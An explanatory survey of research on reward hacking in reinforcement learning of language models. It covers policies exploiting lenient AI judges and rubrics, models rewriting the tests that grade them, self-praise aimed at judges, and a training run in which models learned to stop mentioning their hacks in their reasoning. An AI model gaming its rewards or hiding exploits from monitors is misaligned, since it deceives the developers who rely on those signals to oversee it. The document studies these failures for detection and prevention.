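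The experiment also reproduced the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' work under better control, since both judges faced the same three starting policies. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. That was the only run in which the original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92, the lowest level at which the policy exploited any pattern in the main runs. In eight of the nine runs with held-back judges, this threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur. The exception was a run with General-Verifier, in which the policy exploited nothing despite an exposure of 2.74.

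The record of 12 correct predictions out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 12 runs began from only three starting policies and the core runs produced only four patterns of exploit.

### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, the planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would let through by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests on the hard problems. In each test they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern first, while either the false-positive rate or propensity predicted it would exploit the other. Before training, they recorded their prediction of which pattern the policy would exploit first and when.

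| Judge | Patterns | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited: predicted step, actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "advanced algorithms" / unnamed theorems | 2.13% / 0.59% | 61% / 90% | 3.33 / 1.35 | "advanced algorithms": 82, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "advanced algorithms" / unnamed theorems | 2.16% / 0.39% | 61% / 90% | 3.37 / 0.89 | "advanced algorithms": 81, 50 |
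| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" / "Thought process:" | 2.46% / 0.66% | 69% / 86% | 4.33 / 1.46 | "{": 62, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" / "Thought process:" | 2.58% / 0.56% | 69% / 86% | 4.55 / 1.24 | "{": 59, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | unnamed theorems / fake system notice | 1.40% / 1.87% | 90% / 30% | 3.23 / 1.43 | unnamed theorems: 84, 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | unnamed theorems / fake system notice | 1.59% / 2.02% | 90% / 30% | 3.66 / 1.55 | unnamed theorems: 74, 50 |

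In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Ranking the patterns by false-positive rate would have predicted the wrong one in the first four runs, and ranking them by propensity would have done so in the last two.

The researchers predicted the times from a curve fitted to the main runs, in which exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. Doubling the exposure thus halves the time, as one would expect if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. In practice, the exploited patterns in the main runs had collected anywhere from 234 to 804 rewards before they took off, so the forecasts were loose. For the first run in the table, the 90 percent window ran from step 44 to step 153. All six onsets fell within their windows, but they came early, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step, because the winning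 patterns spread faster than in the main runs.

### Takeovers and patches

Exposure predicts the first exploit, but the policy may later switch to another. In three of the first four runs in the table, the second pattern also rose sharply, 10 to 130 steps after the first, and had replaced it by the end of training. The second pattern had the higher false-positive rate each time.

GRPO's comparison with the group average explains the switch. Early in these runs, the judge accepted a little over 20 percent of answers, so either pattern beat the average, and the more frequent one earned rewards faster. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average approached 69 percent, the judge's acceptance rate for "{". "Thought process:" could still beat that average because the judge accepted it 86 percent of the time. A takeover also requires the policy to keep producing the second pattern. In the first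 run in the table, the appeal to unnamed theorems disappeared from the policy's output before it could take over, and the "advanced algorithms" claim remained dominant.

A developer who discovers an exploit might ban it. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the core runs with one pattern automatically rejected, again recording their predictions beforehand. In two runs, they banned the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited first, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first. In the other two, they banned the pattern that had been exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

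Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the fourth run, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but the policy first exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim, which ranked third. The judge accepted the notice on 30 percent of problems, but it also accepted 26 percent of the starting policy's answers overall, so writing the notice gave the policy almost no advantage.

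The ban worked only on a pattern the researchers already knew about. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated a correction that acts only on exploits found in an earlier audit. When the audit covered a small share of the policy's initial exploits, the final exploitation rate remained high.

### Why hard problems matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on the hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, compared with five to seven times for the easy ones. Of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven had an exploit on the hard set alone and none on the easy set alone. On the easy set, some patterns went unexploited even with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were no more lenient on the hard problems. Early in training, they accepted 14.7 percent of the answers that matched a pattern on each set.

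Much of the difference comes from the way GRPO calculates the advantage. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. The mean reward is q, so an accepted answer, with a reward of 1, is 1 − q above the mean. Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and equals √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

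A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of answers on the hard problems and about 64 percent on the easy ones. The advantage is √3.5, or 1.87, at q = 0.2 and 0.70 at q = 0.64, so each accepted exploit pushed the policy about 2.7 times as strongly on the hard problems.

The judge rejects some exploits, and each rejection pushes the policy away from the pattern. A pattern has a positive average advantage only if its false-positive rate is higher than q. For a pattern with a rate of 61 percent, the average advantage is about +1 on hard problems, where q is 0.2. On easy problems, where q is 0.64, it is slightly negative, so the policy should learn to avoid the pattern. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of exposure that includes this effect, propensity × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)). It also ranked the first exploited pattern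 highest in all 12 runs, and it raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by giving lower scores to patterns that the policy didn't come to exploit on easy problems.

One answer can have a large advantage without the update for the whole group being large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of G answers earn a reward, the update from that prompt is the product of two factors. The first is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, and the second is the average direction that favours the rewarded answers minus the average direction that favours the unrewarded ones. The first factor is 0.33 for a group of eight with one rewarded answer and 0.5 for a group split four and four. But a single rewarded exploit has a weight of 0.33 in the first group, where it is the only rewarded answer, and about 0.13 in the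 second, where it is one of four.

On hard problems, a lone exploit can often be the only answer in its group that the judge accepts, because many groups contain no correct answer. If a policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, about 66 percent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one.

Removing the division by the standard deviation would not help much here. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this division gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. Without it, the advantage of an accepted answer would be 1 − q, or about 0.8 on the hard problems and 0.36 on the easy ones, which is still a ratio of 2.2.

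The hard and easy sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not account for the whole contrast. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) varied the supply of honest reward directly, although without an AI judge. Wu and Tang trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests that graded their code. On medium and hard problems, both models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then attempted honest solutions, and from about step 25 returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of these problems, still did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

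### Exploits without planting

Lyu and colleagues' results concern flaws that planting had already put within the policy's reach. Before planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the total exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than the exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited first. None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. In a separate check against Huang's fine-tuned judge, the unmodified policy produced just five matching answers out of 76,800.

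Yet policies do sometimes find these flaws unaided, as Huang and colleagues' did. Scale may be part of the reason. Their policy wrote 8,192 answers per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450, which is 48 times as many as in one of Lyu's runs. If it had produced matching answers at the same rate, 19 in 174,760, it would have written about 400 by then, a number in the range that preceded exploitation in the smaller study. The comparison is rough because Huang's policy was a different and larger model whose propensities nobody measured, and because each reward has less influence on the update in a larger batch. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment without planting in which five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took hold within about 170 steps.

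Planting exploits is also less artificial than it may seem, because training data can contain them by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write solutions to arithmetic puzzles in a setting where it could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. They kept every solution that passed, as developers often do, and about 1.2 percent of those were cheats. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on the o4-mini solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, now cheated in 80 to 90 percent of their answers at the peak, although Llama-3.1-8B still did not.

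The fine-tuning data also appeared to influence which exploit a model used. After training on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without those solutions, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues provide better evidence on dose than Lyu and colleagues do. With the amount of data held fixed, the sharp rise in cheating came later when 5 percent of the examples were cheats than when 10 or 20 percent were. In Lyu's core runs, the policy exploited a pattern in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

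These results bear on a disagreement that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes. One view is that reinforcement learning tolerates a faulty verifier and that any hacking comes from the starting model. The other is that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking. Exposure suggests that both are partly right, since the policy inherits its propensities and the judge's errors determine which of them training amplifies.

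### Rare, unknown and partial exploits

To calculate exposures, a developer needs a list of patterns and a reliable estimate of how often the policy writes each one. Sampling 4,000 answers was enough for Lyu's small runs. If a pattern doesn't appear in such a sample, its propensity is almost certainly below 0.075 percent, so its exposure with 256 answers per step is at most 0.19. With 8,192 answers per step, the same pattern could earn up to six rewards per step.

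EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate how often GPT-OSS-20b would produce programming exploits when the rate was too low to measure by direct sampling. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on exploits as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. They started the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were several hundred to 100,000 times too low, because most exploits at that stage came from innocent-looking reasoning rather than the talk of cheating used to start the model's reasoning. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would emerge, but this mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

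The 14 patterns also leave out an important class of bad answer. Lyu and colleagues counted an answer only if the pattern dominated it and it contained no real mathematical work, but a policy may instead learn a habit that accompanies real work. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by making an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. The policy mostly put "Certainly" in front of sound reasoning, but when the word was "python", it wrote imitation code with an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect checker.

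Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended on how often the policy initially used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Common phrases that went with wrong answers caused a collapse, while rare ones faded away, even though the checker would always have rewarded them. But rare phrases that went with correct answers could spread, because the policy learned them along with the correct method. Exposure does not account for this link to correctness, which hardly varied among Lyu's patterns because none of them contained any mathematics.

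The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Lyu and colleagues trained a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The resistance of Llama-3.1-8B in *Countdown-Code* suggests that other model families may behave differently.

Six of Lyu's seven judges date from 2025 or earlier. The seventh, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was released in 2026 and accepted "{" on 84.7 percent of problems, but accepted almost none of the other strings. The researchers also audited Qwen3.8-27B, another 2026 model. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of problems, "True" on 0.4 percent, and none of the other 12 strings. Even with the largest propensities that planting had produced, no pattern's exposure would have exceeded 0.17, so they did not train a policy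 against this judge. They therefore have not tested whether a policy would find some other flaw in it.

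## Judges that score with a rubric

Many of the questions that people ask a language model, such as what to do about a persistent cough, have no single correct answer to put in an answer key. To train a policy on such open-ended tasks, developers use rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which every prompt comes with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge, usually a prompted language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that it marks as met:

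R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers that criterion met and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the rubric for the cough question gives 5 points for advising a doctor's visit if the cough lasts more than three weeks, 3 points for naming at least three common causes, and 2 points for making no medical errors. An answer that gives the advice and makes no errors, but names only two causes, scores 0.7. An answer that gives the advice and names three causes, but adds a false claim about antibiotics, scores 0.8. The judge has applied the rubric correctly both times, yet most people would prefer the first answer. A policy can raise its reward without giving better answers, either by finding criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met or, as here, by satisfying a rubric that gives too little weight to something important.

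An error on one criterion can have a large effect on training. If seven of eight answers score 0.6, and the eighth scores 0.7 only because the judge wrongly credited one criterion, GRPO divides the eighth answer's small lead over the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is also small. The eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success under pass/fail grading.

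### A bias planted on purpose

In ordinary rubric training, researchers can't easily tell how much of a rising score is real. They have no answer key, and the judge has several biases at once. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a "controllable hacking environment" for rubric-based training, to get around both problems. They gave the judge one known bias and kept its contribution separate from the rest of the reward:

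reward = clean score + α × bias bonus

One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against the rubric, giving a clean score between 0 and 1. A second copy checked only for one chosen pattern and gave a bonus of 1 if it detected the pattern and 0 otherwise. The bonus's weight, α, was 0.5 in the main runs, so a half-right answer with the pattern earned as much as a perfect answer without it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on the combined reward, and the clean score served as the gold standard. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

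The researchers planted four biases:

- Lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower" in one run and a closing "feel free" in another.
- Tone bias rewarded blessings and other warm closing phrases.
- Self-praise bias rewarded remarks that commended the answer itself, such as a postscript declaring that it met every requirement.
- Format bias rewarded a fixed structure, in this case an answer built in three explicit parts.

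The biases are plausible, because developers of earlier rubric-trained systems had reported self-praise and a flattering tone that nobody had planted. Wang and colleagues tested each bias on two datasets, for a total of eight settings. VerInstruct contains detailed instructions, and HealthBench contains medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

The researchers dated the onset of hacking by combining two signals, each averaged over five training steps. The average gap between the full reward and the clean score had to reach a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. The pattern also had to appear in at least 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent of the answers with a reward of 0.99 or more. For each of the 12 combinations of thresholds, the researchers found the first step at which both conditions held. The onset is the most common of these steps, and the earliest and latest give a range.

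The gap equals α times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16 percent of answers earned it. The definition therefore marks when the pattern spreads, whether or not the clean score falls. In the hacked runs, the clean score typically fell or levelled off while the full reward kept climbing.

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset step (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
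| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | no hacking |
| HealthBench | Format | – | no hacking |

In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bias, even though the bonus was worth half of a perfect clean score. The policy exploited tone bias sooner than any other bias on HealthBench, but never on VerInstruct. A warm closing phrase is natural in a reply to a patient but unusual in a reply to a formatting instruction, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the unexploited patterns were too rare to be exploited.

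Hacking reduced what the policies learned. After training without a planted bias, the policy scored 33.3 percent on IFBench, a test of instruction following, up from 31.7 percent before training. The lexical and format runs ended at 27.3 percent and the self-praise run at 23.7 percent. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bias but fell to 36.1 with self-praise. The lexical and tone runs exploited the judge but still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2.

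On Arena-Hard, however, the policy that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewards some of the habits the policy learned by exploiting its training judge. If so, a second AI judge can be a poor check on a policy trained against the first.

### Early and late onsets

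The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to what they call discoverability, which depends on whether the pattern tends to appear in good answers or bad ones early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio. If p is the share of successful answers that contain the pattern, and q is the share of unsuccessful answers that contain it, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

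An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the pattern is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. Self-praise on VerInstruct has a ratio of 0.53, which would result if 10 percent of the successful answers and about 17 percent of the unsuccessful ones praised themselves.

A pattern that earns a bonus from the judge is reinforced more strongly if it tends to appear in good answers, because those answers also score well without the bonus. In bad answers, the low score without it cancels some or all of the advantage. Egashira and colleagues found something similar with their three-token phrases, which could spread from a low starting rate if they tended to appear in correct answers.

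The pattern in the table fits this account, but six hacked runs are few for a correlation. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, which for six points falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. Four of the six points come from two biases, each tested on both datasets. The ratios are also noisy. When the researchers changed only α, the ratio for lexical bias on HealthBench varied between 0.79 and 0.91, so the differences among the four highest values in the table may mean little. The clear difference is between self-praise, with ratios near 0.55 and onsets after step 450, and the other biases.

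Propensity could also explain part of that contrast. The second judge gives the bonus whenever it detects the pattern, so the planted biases should differ little in false-positive rate, and differences in exposure would come mainly from how often the policy writes each pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the two unexploited settings to rarity and the six onsets to the odds ratio, but the experiment did not vary these factors independently. Self-praise may have come late because it was rare, because it tended to accompany bad answers, or both.

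Their second concept, exploitability, is how quickly the pattern spreads after the onset. In five of the six hacked runs, the pattern's frequency rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps. The exception was format bias on VerInstruct. To find out why, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern, in 300 trials per bias. It succeeded every time with the lexical patterns, 98.7 percent of the time with the tone patterns and 95 percent with self-praise, but only 66 percent of the time with the three-part format. A policy that can't reliably produce a pattern on request will also earn the bonus less reliably in training.

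Raising the bonus did not overcome this difficulty. With α at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format pattern reached a frequency of 20 percent at steps 171, 171 and 169, and each time took about 140 more steps to reach 30 percent. A bigger bonus did speed up discovery for lexical bias on HealthBench, where the pattern reached 20 percent at steps 139, 93 and 80, then took only 18 to 29 more steps to reach 60 percent. The size of a judge's bias thus made a large difference only when the policy could easily write the pattern. All these results come from a single 4-billion-parameter policy.

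### Errors that nobody planted

A planted bias is easy to track, but it always rewards the same thing by the same amount. A real judge's errors depend on the question, the criterion and the wording of the answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training the same policy against a weaker and a stronger judge.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts in one pair of runs and 19,800 science prompts in the other. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. The two runs in each field differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in the weak-judge run and GPT-OSS-120B in the strong-judge run.

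The gold standard was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 percent in both fields.

Mahmoud and colleagues then measured how many of the policy's gains were false. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart, on 300 test prompts in each field, and identified the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by each criterion's points.

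| Training judge | Field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The error percentages from before training are shares of all criteria, including those the answers met, so they are lower than false-positive rates would be. They also make training against the judge look safer than it was. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one in ten medical criteria before training, but by the end of training about two in three of the policy's newest medical gains were false.

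The rate would rise somewhat even if the policy were not learning to exploit anything, because once real improvement slows, a larger share of new credits comes from criteria on which the judge's verdict happens to flip from one answer to the next. But the other measurements also point to exploitation. The weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

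Even the policy trained against the weak judge finished well above its starting point. This outcome is milder than the collapses on mathematics problems, where the policy ended up writing braces or empty openers. An answer that meets half of its criteria gets half the reward, so a policy can earn some reward on nearly every prompt without fooling the judge, and groups in which only answers that fool the judge get credit are rare.

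Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation of the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under that judge with Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both models earned higher scores from the panel, but their share of wrong new credits started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues also found that policy size made little difference when they compared two policies with a reward model as the judge.

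GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and the researchers sorted the diagnoses into three groups. In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unsaid, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the other 29.4 percent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

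These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy benefited increasingly from all the judge's forms of leniency together, unlike in the experiments where one string took over the policy's output. But the categories are broad, and GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave the subject matter out of its diagnoses, so heavy use of one exploit within a category could have gone unnoticed.

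The evidence that a strong judge still gets exploited is less secure than the evidence that a weak one does. The researchers compared all the graders with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on the medical criteria and 80.1 on the science criteria, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The members of the panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so by this test they were no better than GPT-OSS-120B, the judge they were correcting, and some of the 15 to 28 percent of new credits that they rejected may have been deserved. Each configuration also had only one training run.

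### A good judge with a bad rubric

Better judging does not help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the policy trained against the strong medical judge with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it was not.

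The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the averages indicate what training had changed.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy was better only at completeness because the rubrics mostly rewarded what an answer included. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6 percent went to things it should avoid, such as false statements. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a good answer but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

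Training changed the policy in line with the rubric's weights. The share of criteria it satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for things to include, and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for things to avoid. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, because a policy can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

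Longer answers contained more claims and so more false ones. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated (−0.01). The rubric rewarded the policy for saying more, and the policy kept making errors at the same rate. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test this explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

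The stronger judge reduced the damage. In the medical runs, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with the policy before training. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to things to avoid, the same medical policy lost only 0.24 points overall. HealthBench also uses different prompts, so its more balanced rubrics may not explain the smaller loss.

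The judges without a rubric are not a neutral measure of quality. They were told to rate conciseness separately and to count false claims, which counts against a long answer. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people compare the whole answers, and a doctor might value the extra completeness more than the panel did. Still, AI judges' known bias toward long answers can't explain the result, because all three preferred the short ones.

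The policy also needs very little exploration to exploit a flaw in the rubric. Its answers already vary in length and coverage, and the longer ones in each group tend to meet more criteria, so training can begin to favour them from the first step. The policy doesn't have to find a strange string or a rare phrase first. An audit of the judge's errors wouldn't reveal the flaw, because the judge is applying the rubric correctly.

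*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the policy doesn't optimize against a fixed rubric. Every 20 steps, it also counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Dropping criteria at random can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks, so repairing the rubric seems the more direct way to address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

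### Finding the onset from the training logs

A developer who suspects hacking usually has only a log of prompts, answers and rewards, without a clean score. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent to work from such logs. It can read the answers from any training step, count words and patterns, run its own analysis code and keep a list of hypotheses. In its successful searches, it first compared answers from the beginning, middle and end of training, then guessed at a pattern that had become more common, and then narrowed down the period in which the pattern increased sharply.

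The researchers tested the agent on the six hacked runs, hiding the clean score and the bonus. Running on Qwen3.5-plus, it placed the onsets at steps 482, 132, 86, 75, 383 and 454, a total error of 120 steps. Format bias on VerInstruct accounted for 82 of those steps, but the pattern spread so gradually that the agent's late answer still fell within the reference range. The same model inside Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps, and Claude Code with Anthropic's own models had errors of 269 to 420. The specialized agent cost about five cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with an Opus model.

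Two simpler monitors did much worse. Each looked at 16 evenly spaced steps, one at a time, and read the policy's reasoning as well as its answers. Both missed all three HealthBench runs, and showing one monitor the reward did not help. An invitation to ask further questions looks harmless in any single medical answer and becomes suspicious only when compared with answers from earlier in training.

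The agent was better at finding when the behavior changed than at identifying what the change was. With another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it dated the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described the behavior as a format template. The agent also needs enough effort to search properly. In an early trial with a weaker model, it compared only the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. Because every test run contained hacking, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two settings in which no hacking occurred would have been a natural way to test this.

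Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that uses neither the logs nor another judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the policy would have found those answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the answers the policy writes without seeing the criteria become more like those it would write if it could see them. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it didn't show that the runs against the weak judge should have stopped earlier. The gap can suggest when to stop training, but it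 can't be used to identify what the policy is exploiting.

In the same test, the untrained medical policy earned 0.75 from the panel when its prompt included the rubric's criteria and 0.25 when it didn't. Training against the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. The policy could already write answers that met most of the criteria, but it lacked information about what they were.

### Reports from production training

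Academic experiments use small policies and, in CHERRL's case, deliberately biased judges. Laboratories' own documents give some indication of what happens in larger training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's frontier model Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading during training, but only rarely. The behaviour was much more common in the controlled runs in which a pattern spread through much of the output.

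Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the LessWrong post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common in relative terms. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

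The penalty in effect trained the policy to optimize its written reasoning against a flawed judge. The policy could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and the judge could not distinguish the two. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning may therefore weaken any monitor that relies on reading it.

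## Models that grade their own work

In the experiments so far, one model has usually written the answers and another has judged them. A developer can also use a single model for both jobs. This saves the cost of a separate judge, and if training makes the model better at judging as well as answering, its rewards should become more accurate. But when the model grades answers, it may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing them.

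### Self-rewarding training

An influential early version of this idea comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and trained it in three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This produced the first model, M1.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst and trained M1 on 3,964 such pairs with DPO, which produced M2.
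3. M2 wrote and graded new answers in the same way, and training on 6,942 of its pairs produced M3.

Because each model supplied fresh answers for the next round, exploration continued from one round to the next.

Later versions of the model did better than earlier ones in two tests judged by GPT-4, but not on tests with fixed correct answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 percent for M1 to 15.4 percent for M2 and 20.4 percent for M3. In a direct comparison, M3 beat M2 on 47.7 percent of prompts and lost on 12.5 percent. Claude 2's verdicts also determined when each round of training stopped. The average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, which Yuan and colleagues note may explain part of the gain. From M1 to M3, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on GSM8K and from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The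 researchers suggest that their training prompts had little to do with those skills.

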